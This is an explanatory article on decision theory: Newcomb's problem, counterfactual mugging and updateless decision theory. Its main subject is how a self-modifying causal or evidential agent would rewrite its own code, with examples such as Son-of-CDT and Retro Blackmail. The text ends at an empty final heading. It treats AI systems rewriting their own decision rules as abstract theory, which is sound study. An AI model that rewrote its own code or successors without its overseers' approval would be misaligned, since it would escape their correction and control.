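# How self-modification and updateless commitment can fix an agent's first decision theory and prior in place

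## What is a decision theory, and why might an agent replace its own?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs, preferences and options. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use most of the same tools and agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree about cases in which someone has predicted what the agent will do. Those cases have divided the field into rival theories since the late 1960s.

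For people, the dispute between decision theories is mostly about advice, since a person can accept a new theory and go on choosing much as before. But a program that can edit its own code, or write the program that replaces it, can change the rule by which it chooses. It must use its current rule to decide whether to make that change, so the rule it starts with could influence every rule it adopts later.

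### Expected utility, priors and policies

The rival theories all start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that studying raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the student should study.

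Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the word "if" in phrases like "the probability of passing if I study". Every interpretation gives the student the same answer here, because studying helps cause a pass. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss has no influence on the second. A decision theory has to specify whether an agent should count its own acts as evidence in this way, consider only what they cause, or consider something else.

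An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before taking its observations into account. To *update* is to replace those probabilities with ones that reflect what the agent has seen. Suppose an agent draws two balls, without replacement, from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Its prior probability that the second ball is red is one half. If it sees that the first ball is red and updates, that probability falls to four in nine.

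An *act* is a single thing the agent does, while a *policy* is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. "Bet on white after a red ball, and on red after a white one" is a policy. An agent can pick its policy in advance, using the prior, or it can observe, update and then pick an act. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the two methods lead to the same behaviour in ordinary problems and differ only in certain problems that resemble Newcomb's.

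### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent stands before two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega, has already studied the agent and left. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing, and the agent knows all this.

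| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. They count a dollar as one unit of utility, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice can't affect whether the closed box is full. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning,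 so it has almost certainly left the closed box empty.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. If an EDT agent learned that it had one-boxed, it would think the closed box was full with probability 0.99, so it would expect $990,000. If it learned that it had two-boxed, it would expect a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an average of $11,000. It therefore takes one box and usually leaves with $1,000,000.

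**Logical decision theory (LDT)** is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run or predicted. Similarly, two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. An LDT agent treats the predictor like a second calculator, because an accurate prediction must somehow reproduce the agent's reasoning. When the agent imagines its reasoning ending in "take both", it imagines the prediction changing to match. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and takes one.

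EDT and LDT agents both end up rich here, but the theories differ in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the owner will pay on getting the letter, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. An EDT owner who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. This is a poor use of $1,000 because the payment does not affect whether the house has termites, and a CDT owner refuses for that reason. An LDT owner also refuses, because a different output of the owner's algorithm would have changed whether the letter arrived but not the state of the house.

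LDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output. But an algorithm with a fixed input has only one possible output, so any other output is logically impossible. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from statements that may turn out to be false, but nobody had a general method for this when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they list the lack of one as LDT's main drawback compared with CDT. It does little harm in Newcomb's problem, where it is obvious what else would have to change if the output were different.

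### Counterfactual mugging

EDT's success in Newcomb's problem depends on the box being closed. If the box is transparent and an EDT agent sees the million inside, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because it has already updated on seeing the money. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. A predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty. The agent loses the million because it updates on what it sees before choosing.

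Vladimir Nesov made this point in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later theory took shape. Omega, who predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 and nothing otherwise. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses these figures, while Nesov's original stakes were $100 and $10,000.

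| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, then, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $45 (half of $100, minus half of $10). If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $10, and the agent cannot receive the $100, which was available only on tails. Omega will not come back and the agent has no reputation to protect, so paying costs $10 and brings in nothing.

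A CDT agent refuses, since paying has no good effects. An EDT agent also refuses. It accepts that its choice matches Omega's prediction perfectly, but it has seen heads and now assigns zero probability to tails. Both agents would have agreed that paying was the better policy if someone had asked them early enough. The usual statement of the problem leaves out the possibility that Omega's prediction involves a simulation so detailed that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may pay even after updating.

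People disagree about whether it is rational to pay. Many feel that a deal nobody offered them in advance cannot bind them. But the puzzle isolates whether an agent judges its acts by the probabilities it has now or by the ones it started with.

### Updateless decision theory

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** says that an agent should follow the policy that is best according to its prior, without first updating on what it has observed. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though the name came later. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can access its own source code, receives all its memories and sensations as a string of data, and must return an output. The agent considers the programs that might describe its world, finds where they call its own algorithm with that input, and returns the output that makes those programs run best overall. It never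 discards worlds because its observations have excluded them, and it ignores them only if its choice makes no difference to them. In the mugging, the agent still considers the tails world after seeing heads, because what it does on heads affects what Omega pays on tails.

The rule can be written in one line. For each policy π, take the expected utility of following π, using the prior, and follow the policy for which that number is highest:

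π* = argmax over π of E[ U | the agent's policy is π ]

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes this as a procedure. The agent scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it considers any input, keeps the best one, and uses it to look up the answer when an input arrives. As long as it remembers that mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. The agent still responds to evidence, since its policy can give different acts for different observations. Dai shows this with an urn like the one above, where an updateless agent that wants its predictions to be accurate names the same odds as one that updates. But the agent does not change the probabilities it used to judge the policy.

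Dai's first version instead chose one act at a time, picking the response to the current observation that was best according to the agent's prior. The agent's choices for different observations could therefore fail to coordinate. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. The agent knows which press it is on, so the two presses are responses to different observations. If its prior makes it likely that it presses red on the other try, red looks better on this one, and it can end up pressing red both times and getting only $5. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once, which makes pressing green both times the best choice.

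Some LDT theories do update: an agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised, revises its probabilities on what it has seen and only then asks which output of its algorithm would be best, so that on seeing heads it keeps its $10. A UDT agent leaves out the revision and pays, which is why LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* rates UDT as clearly superior in such cases. (The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, in the form they prefer, also picks policies, and so belongs on the updateless side.)

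### Rewriting oneself as a choice

An agent that expects to meet Omega, and knows it will then choose badly by its current standards, has a reason to constrain its later choice. People do this with contracts and deposits. Nesov mentions a side agreement under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it ever refuses to give Omega the $100. A program can constrain itself more directly by changing its own code.

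An agent decides whether to modify itself as it decides anything else: it works out the expected utility of each available act and takes the best. Some of these acts result in a different agent, called its *successor*. If the agent leaves itself alone, it still has a successor, which chooses as it does now. In Demski and colleagues' formal model, the self-modifying acts are a subset of the agent's ordinary acts, and each comes with a list of the responses it will force to particular observations. An earlier self *trusts* a later one when it has the chance to modify the later self and does not prefer to.

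An agent uses its current decision theory to judge whether to replace that theory, because it has no independent standard. A CDT agent ranks possible successors by their causal effects, an EDT agent by what it would learn from having produced them, and a UDT agent by how well the policy of producing them does under its prior. An agent can find the arguments for another theory persuasive, but it still uses its current theory to decide what to do about them.

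Newcomb's problem shows how such a choice can go against the chooser's own theory. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Omega will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. Omega hasn't made its prediction yet, so what the agent does to its code on Monday will help cause that prediction. If the agent turns itself into a one-boxer, Omega will probably predict this and fill the box, so its successor can expect $990,000. If it leaves itself alone, its successor can expect $11,000. On causal grounds alone, the rewrite is worth $979,000, and the agent should be willing to pay nearly that much for it. But without the rewrite, the agent would still follow CDT on Wednesday and take both boxes.

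Not all defenders of CDT see this as an embarrassment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational, because preparing for the problem and facing it are two different decisions. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents the same behavior less favorably. In its example, a CDT agent would pay $100 before Omega's visit for an armed assistant who will shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After Omega has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant home if it unexpectedly got the chance.

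The timing of a chance to self-modify also matters, in ways that depend on the agent's current theory. Suppose an agent is offered a free conversion into one that pays in the counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory considers this offer, assuming that Omega predicts by copying the agent at a definite time. According to the entry, a CDT agent accepts only before Omega makes the copy, since a later change to the agent cannot cause a change in the copy. An EDT agent accepts until it learns how the coin fell. A UDT agent doesn't need the conversion, because it would pay anyway.

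So after the copying but before the coin is visible, a CDT agent and an EDT agent can have the same goals and the same beliefs about Omega and the coin, yet disagree about whether to accept. The one that accepts becomes a payer, and the other remains a refuser. Each can then rewrite itself again, using its current rule. If agents that start from different theories keep doing this, do they eventually converge, or does the first theory have an effect that no later rewrite will remove?

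## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

A CDT agent that can write any successor it likes will generally write one that, in Newcomb's problem, takes one box if the rewrite helped cause the prediction and both boxes if it didn't. This successor is not an LDT agent, so the agent's first theory still affects every later version. Arbital shows why with a version of the problem that specifies when each event happens.

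### The seven o'clock rewrite

Suppose that at 7:00 a CDT agent gains the power to edit its own code, and that it expects to face Newcomb's problem at 9:00. For simplicity, assume the predictor never errs. It scans the agent's code at either 6:00 or 8:00.

If the scan comes at 8:00, the rewrite helps cause the prediction, as it did in the Monday-to-Wednesday example. A one-boxing successor gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxing one gets $1,000, so CDT favours writing a one-boxer.

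If the scan came at 6:00, nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can change the prediction. The usual CDT argument for taking both boxes then already applies at 7:00, two hours before the choice. Whatever the probability *q* that the closed box is full, a two-boxing successor can expect $1,000 more than a one-boxing one.

The successor does not have to treat both cases alike, since its code can make the choice depend on when the scan took place.

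| Successor | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box after a late scan, both after an early one | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The mixed successor matches or beats the others in both columns, so a CDT agent picks it. If the agent thinks the two scan times are equally likely, it values the mixed successor at $500 more than a successor that always takes one box, and at $499,500 more than staying unmodified.

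The agent writes the exception for early scans even if it expects the predictor to foresee it. A predictor that reads the code at 6:00 can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7:00, and what the successor will do at 9:00. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the successor gets $1,000. The agent can anticipate this and set *q* to zero. It still prefers to include the exception because, by its causal reasoning, a one-boxing successor would find the same empty box and get nothing.

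Logical decision theorists use the name **Son-of-CDT** for the mixed successor that CDT would choose. The agent can write this successor without listing the problems it will face. One general instruction is enough: reason like an LDT agent about predictors and copies whose behaviour causally depends on the rewrite, and like a CDT agent about all others.

That instruction also covers cases where the successor sees its prize before it acts. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver will take the traveller to town only if he expects to get $1,000 on arrival. A CDT agent would have no causal reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves it in the desert. But if the agent rewrites itself at 7:00 and meets the driver at 8:00, the driver reads the successor's face, so the agent writes a successor that pays. If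 the agent values its life at $1,000,000, this is worth $999,000 to it. The same successor would pay nothing to a driver who relied on a file from 6:00, before the rewrite.

### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same successor by a more general argument. They are answering the objection to their own field that designers need not worry about which decision theory an intelligent system starts with, because the system has reason to improve the way it makes decisions. They agree that a CDT agent would repair many of its own failures, but ask whether the repairs would produce a good decision theory.

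One test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that the players are identical deterministic programs and know it. A causal decision theorist treats the other player's move as fixed and assigns some probability *p* to that move being "cooperate". Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

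Soares and Fallenstein then add chances to self-modify, before and after the copying:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

At step 1, the agent can see that the copy will inherit whatever code it writes. If it leaves CDT in place, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If the agent reaches step 3 without rewriting itself, the other player already exists separately, and changing its own code won't change the other player's. Rewriting itself to cooperate would then be worth 2*p*, against 2*p* + 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone. The other player reasons the same way, so both get 1.

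The copying does not have to be perfect for the agent to prefer a cooperating successor. If the agent expects the copy to match its move only 90% of the time, rewriting itself to cooperate at step 1 has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for a successor that defects.

The agent imagines the alternatives differently at step 3 than at step 1, though it wants the same thing and hasn't learned anything it didn't expect. To evaluate an act, CDT takes a model of causes and effects, sets the act directly, holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence, and recalculates the rest. At step 1 it recalculates both players' moves, but by step 3 it holds the other player's move fixed.

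Soares and Fallenstein use *optimization target* to mean an agent's preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. In their terms, CDT's optimization target drifts. The agent maximizes the same utility at steps 1 and 3, but each time according to counterfactuals built at that step. At step 1 the agent can foresee the drift and has a reason to prevent it, because by its own standard the drift will reduce its utility by 1 unit.

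A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself at time *t* tells its successor, Son-of-CDT, to choose from then on whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time *t*. If the agent rewrites itself at step 1, its successor cooperates with its copy at step 4, even though cooperating no longer causes anything good. The successor also defects, at any later date, against a copy that someone made before step 1. According to Arbital, this holds even if the earlier copy gains the power to edit itself at the same moment and turns itself into the same algorithm. Two identical agents running Son-of-CDT would then defect against each other because they separated before rewriting themselves.

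Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems that approximate CDT would get better at meeting their existing standard for making decisions, but would not by default replace it with a better one. A designer therefore can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system. In their Retro Blackmail problem, an extortionist who has the agent's original source code can exploit what the agent leaves unchanged when it rewrites itself.

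### Which predictions depend on the rewrite

"Before" and "after" 7:00 are shorthand for causal dependence. In early discussions on LessWrong, people described the successor as caring about decisions that others make after the rewrite, and a reader soon pointed out that it should matter whether those decisions causally depend on the rewrite. The two usually go together, since causes come before their effects, but a decision can come after the rewrite without depending on it.

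Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory rewrites itself at 7:00. A predictor copies the agent's code at 6:59 but waits until 9:00 to work out from that copy how the agent will have rewritten itself and what its successor, Son-of-CDT, will do. The prediction comes two hours after the rewrite, but the rewrite can't affect it, because the copied code would have been the same whatever the agent wrote at 7:00. Son-of-CDT therefore takes both boxes. If another predictor scans the running successor at 9:00, Son-of-CDT takes only one. The two predictors may be equally accurate and may know all the same facts about the agent's behaviour.

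Distance can have the same effect as an old snapshot. A predictor ten light-years away might have received the agent's original code long ago and make its prediction a year after the rewrite. No signal from the rewrite can reach the predictor in time to affect the prediction, so the successor treats the prediction as fixed. Likewise, if a predictor relies on something settled at the agent's origin, as a human's DNA is settled at conception, then according to CDT no rewrite after that origin would help.

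Some correlations involve no prediction, as in Arbital's example of an election in which many voters reason in much the same way. An LDT voter treats its decision as deciding for everyone whose reasoning matches its own, while a CDT voter considers only the effect of its own vote. Becoming Son-of-CDT hardly changes this. The agent's self-modification didn't cause the other voters to reason as they do, so its successor still counts only one vote.

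The agent may also be uncertain whether the prediction depends on its rewrite. Suppose the successor cannot tell whether the predictor used an old file or a new scan, and that at 7:00 the agent gives probability *r* to the new scan. Writing a one-boxer then causes an expected gain of *r* × $1,000,000 and gives up the $1,000 in the open box, so it is the better choice when *r* is above 0.1%. With Newcomb's stakes, Son-of-CDT takes both boxes only if it is almost sure that the prediction does not depend on the rewrite.

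### Why later successors keep the same moment

Son-of-CDT may itself get chances to edit its code or build other agents. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that these later rewrites don't move the dividing line set by the first one. Every agent descended from Son-of-CDT still checks whether a predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the code.

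Suppose Son-of-CDT, which takes only one box if the predictor scanned it after 7:00 and both boxes otherwise, can edit itself at 10:00 and will face the boxes at 11:00. A CDT agent rewriting itself for the first time at 10:00 would set the cutoff at 10:00. But Son-of-CDT judges its options by the counterfactuals of 7:00. By those, moving the cutoff to 10:00 would mean taking both boxes from a predictor that scanned at 9:30, and so getting $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Moving it back to 5:00 would mean taking only one box from a predictor that scanned at 6:00, which gives up $1,000 and gains nothing, since that prediction had already been made by 7:00. Son-of-CDT therefore keeps its cutoff at 7:00, and for the same reason it gives the same cutoff to any agent it builds.

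A CDT agent that hasn't modified itself doesn't treat 7:00 as special. If two CDT agents start with the same code, goals and beliefs, but one edits itself at 7:00 and the other only at 10:00, they will permanently disagree about how to respond to predictors that scanned them between those times, and neither will see any reason to adopt the other's rule. The first will take one box and collect $1,000,000, while the second will take both and collect $1,000.

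A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors therefore loses by waiting, because its successors will still follow CDT when they deal with any predictor that scanned it before the rewrite. Arbital says that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using CDT for more than 500 milliseconds. But even an agent that rewrites itself that fast is too late to influence predictions made by people who had its source code before it first ran.

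### Would CDT really write the exception?

The argument did not originally include the exception for early predictions. According to abramdemski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Yudkowsky's original paper on timeless decision theory argued that a CDT agent facing problems like Newcomb's would change itself into a TDT agent. However, Yudkowsky defended the exception on LessWrong against readers who thought CDT would have no motive to write it. Arbital later gave the usual statement of the result and the name Son-of-CDT.

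One of those readers pointed out that the agent at 7:00 is choosing between programs, not between boxes, and asked why it would add a clause about early scans. Yudkowsky answered that the clause secures the $1,000 in the open box whenever the scan came early and, according to CDT, loses nothing. The two eventually traced their disagreement to an ambiguity in the set-up. Standard CDT doesn't specify how self-modification works, so the agent could dictate its successor's behaviour case by case, or it could just pick a general-purpose algorithm and let it run.

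If the only algorithms available are plain CDT and plain LDT, the agent compares a gain of $999,000 after a late scan with a loss of $1,000 after an early one. It chooses plain LDT if it thinks the probability of a late scan is above 0.1%. It could also choose plain LDT if the exception cost too much to write or run, since the exception is worth only $500 when early and late scans are equally likely. The argument for Son-of-CDT therefore assumes that the agent can control its successor's design in detail and at little cost.

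Even with complete control over the rewrite, a CDT agent would not turn itself into a plain LDT agent, although plain LDT successors do get richer. A predictor that scanned the agent at 6:00 and foresaw an LDT successor would have filled the box, while one that foresaw Son-of-CDT would have left it empty. But a CDT agent ranks rewrites by their effects, and a rewrite at 7:00 can't affect what was put in the box at 6:00. An agent that wrote a one-boxer because "the predictor already knows what I'm about to do" would have stopped using CDT before it changed its code. Someone who argued on LessWrong that CDT would choose plain LDT later realised that they had been imagining a predictor that revises its prediction when the new agent appears. In that problem the rewrite does cause the prediction, so Son-of-CDT takes one box.

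As in the mugging, the agent might suspect that it is only the 6:00 predictor's simulation of the real agent, in which case what it writes would causally affect the prediction. Suppose it gives this a probability of 1% and cares how much the real agent wins. Writing a one-boxing successor then has an expected gain of about $10,000 in return for giving up $1,000, so CDT itself would drop the exception. This reply is fairly strong for predictors that simulate the agent, but it doesn't help with those that reason about the code more abstractly, because they create no second agent that the one choosing might turn out to be.

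*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* defends part of the original claim, that an agent would rewrite itself to use logical counterfactuals as well as to choose policies without updating. In its example, Omega would offer an agent called Sandy favourable bets on distant digits of pi, but it can't enforce payment, so it bets only with agents it predicts will pay. Sandy already chooses policies in advance, and would pay a lost bet on a coin. But after losing a bet on a digit, Sandy can prove that the digit could not have been different. Sandy then leaves the winning case out of its calculation, and paying no longer looks worthwhile. Omega predicts this and doesn't offer the bet, which gives Sandy a reason to self-modify.

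The example gives a CDT agent a reason to take logical connections seriously in its future dealings, as Son-of-CDT does. But the gain comes from offers Omega has yet to make, which depend on the rewrite, so the example gives Sandy no reason to honour a prediction that Omega made from an old copy of the code. abramdemski also concedes that Omega must already be using some notion of counterfactual to decide whom to trust, and may just be forcing that notion on Sandy.

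Every predictor so far has responded only to what the agent does, but Arbital describes two characters who respond to how it thinks. Upsilon fills the closed box only for agents whose reason for one-boxing is that "one-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" alphabetically. Omicron hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. If a CDT agent expects Upsilon to inspect its code after 7:00, it will turn itself into an agent that chooses alphabetically. If it expects Omicron, it will remove any trace of CDT that Omicron might recognise.

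These cases are counterexamples to the claim that CDT always writes Son-of-CDT. If the reward for writing a particular piece of source code is large enough, CDT will write it. But so will EDT and LDT, so we learn little about CDT in particular. The result assumes that others respond to the agent's behaviour and not to the reasoning that produced it. This assumption fits a lender or a blackmailer reasonably well, since they want to know whether the agent will pay, but it may fit poorly for a developer who inspects a system's code and shuts down designs they dislike.

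### What an evidential decision theorist would write

Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is unstable under self-modification in a similar way and for similar reasons. But an EDT agent would rewrite itself to handle a different set of cases than a CDT agent would, because it treats the rewrite as evidence about everything correlated with it, including past events.

If an EDT agent writes a one-boxer at 7:00, after the predictor scanned its code at 6:00, it learns that an accurate predictor will have foreseen a one-boxer, and so that the closed box is almost certainly full. It therefore has no reason to make an exception for scans made before the rewrite. But if it has already looked inside the box, a rewrite can't tell it anything more about the contents. When judging policies, the successor of an EDT agent therefore treats what its parent knew at the time of the rewrite as settled and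 ignores whatever it learns afterwards.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how much this can matter with a case called Evidential Blackmail, a version of the termite letter with larger sums. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher asks it for $100 million on the same terms as in the termite letter. Once the message arrives, an EDT agent pays, as the EDT homeowner did.

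If the agent can rewrite itself before it knows whether a message will come, it instead compares the expected losses of its possible successors. A successor that pays will get the message and lose $100 million if there is no scandal, and will lose $150 million if there is one, for an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A successor that refuses will lose money only if there is a scandal, for an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $99.6 million to become a refuser. After the message arrives, it would not make the change even if it were free.

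The counterfactual mugging works the same way. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* mentions the view that an agent should pay Omega if it had the chance to commit beforehand, but not if it was "born into" the problem. An EDT agent follows this pattern. The next table compares the two kinds of successor, assuming their parents rewrite themselves at 7:00 and Omega predicts by copying the agent.

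| Situation | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box, scan at 8:00 | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Closed box, scan at 6:00 | Takes both | Takes one box |
| Transparent box, scan at 6:00, million first visible at 9:00 | Takes both | Takes one box |
| Mugging, copy made at 8:00, coin tossed at 8:30 | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging, copy made at 6:00, coin first visible at 8:00 | Refuses | Pays |
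| Mugging, parent already knew the coin had landed heads | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row shows that a CDT agent also locks in the knowledge it already has. Like the EDT agent, it has updated on everything it saw before 7:00, so it will not give up $10 for the sake of a tails outcome it has already ruled out. It differs from the EDT agent only in having a further restriction about causes.

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent does not always turn into an updateless version of EDT that starts from whatever the parent knew at 7:00, though the table might suggest that it does. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other person's successor $10. Neither side can observe or predict anything about the other. Alice can build either a machine that never pays or an updateless agent that picks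 whichever act looks best by her prior. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build an updateless agent, and she thinks two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her own choice of what to build is no evidence about what Bob will build or what his successor will do.

If Alice builds the updateless agent, it will treat its payment as evidence that Bob's agent pays too, so it will value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and pay. But Alice thinks Bob's successor will act the same way whichever agent she builds, so a successor that pays would just be $1 poorer. She follows EDT, so she builds the machine that never pays.

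Alice's choice and her successor's choice are correlated with different things. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to cooperate based on the correlations the parent had when it made the change, and to ignore any new correlations of its own. The successor should even look for evidence about whom its parent was correlated with, and adjust whom it helps to match. The difference between the two sets of correlations doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor foresees both the rewrite and the later choice.

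People disagree about how often the two sets of correlations differ. One commenter on *in defense of open minded udt* uses Finnveden's argument to doubt that even UDT *tiles*. A design tiles if an agent with that design doesn't want to change it in its later self or successors. The reply is that the counterexample would disappear if a rewrite had the same correlations as the later act it enforces, and that theorems about tiling have to assume something like this anyway. The critic accepts that the assumption would be enough but thinks it is a big one. When a human programs an AI to do something, the human's decision is presumably correlated mostly with those of other humans and evolved species. A superintelligence that makes the same decision a thousand years later, on a computer the size of Jupiter, is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. The critic seems right about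 cases like that, where the parent and the successor think so differently, but the assumption is much easier to accept for an agent that edits a few lines of its own code.

The timing of the first rewrite is also awkward for an EDT agent. If it waits, it may learn how a coin fell and lose the chance to commit to a policy for both outcomes, but if it rewrites itself early, it knows little when it chooses that policy. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* favours the successor of EDT over UDT partly because the parent can use everything it knows at each rewrite, including any mathematics it has worked out by then. The post warns that this advantage disappears if the agent starts to modify itself as soon as it exists, when it knows essentially nothing. It recommends keeping self-modification tools away from a new agent unless someone can safely undo the changes and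 restart it.

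## What can the successor not repair?

Son-of-CDT still reasons like a CDT agent about any prediction that does not depend on the rewrite. Someone who holds a copy of the agent's original code can make money from this. Even if the agent foresees this and can remove the danger for free, by its own reckoning it should decline.

### Blackmail from the original code

Soares and Fallenstein start with an ordinary case of blackmail. An AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly obtains its source code and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

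Once the virus is out, a CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that was sure to refuse would never face the demand, so a CDT agent that expects someone to steal its code tomorrow has a good causal reason to become such an agent today.

In **Retro Blackmail**, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent then gets a chance to install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and must work out from the original code whether the agent will install the patch.

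A CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as outside its control, because nothing it does now can change the old file or what follows from it. Let *p* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus.

| | Loss if the virus comes | Loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | $150 million | $0 | *p* × $150 million |
| Decline the patch | $100 million | $0 | *p* × $100 million |

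Declining is better by *p* × $50 million, so the agent declines even though the patch is free. The researcher works this out from the old code, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

The agent might even pay to avoid the patch. If it is certain that the instance of itself in the researcher's prediction will decline, then *p* is 1 and staying unpatched is worth $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that it would then pay $49 million to prevent the patch. With the $100 million for the researcher, it would lose $149 million, while an agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

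An LDT agent does accept the patch. It expects the instance of itself in the researcher's prediction to consider the same patch and reach the same conclusion. If it accepts, the researcher predicts that it will refuse to pay and never releases the virus, but if it declines, the researcher predicts that it will pay. The agent therefore expects to lose nothing by accepting and $100 million by declining.

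Choosing policies in advance is not enough to get this result. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the best policy without updating but still ranks policies by their causal effects. This version refuses in the ordinary blackmail case but pays in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there as well, it would have to treat the researcher's prediction as another output of its own algorithm.

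The agent's doubts about the researcher's methods also help less here than in Newcomb's problem, where a 0.1% chance that the prediction depended on the rewrite was enough for a CDT agent to write a one-boxing successor. Suppose the agent assigns probability *r* to the researcher examining its new code, and is sure that a prediction from the old code would lead to blackmail. Installing the patch has an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × $150 million. Declining costs $100 million either way, so the agent installs the patch only if *r* is above one third.

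### Why more intelligence would not help

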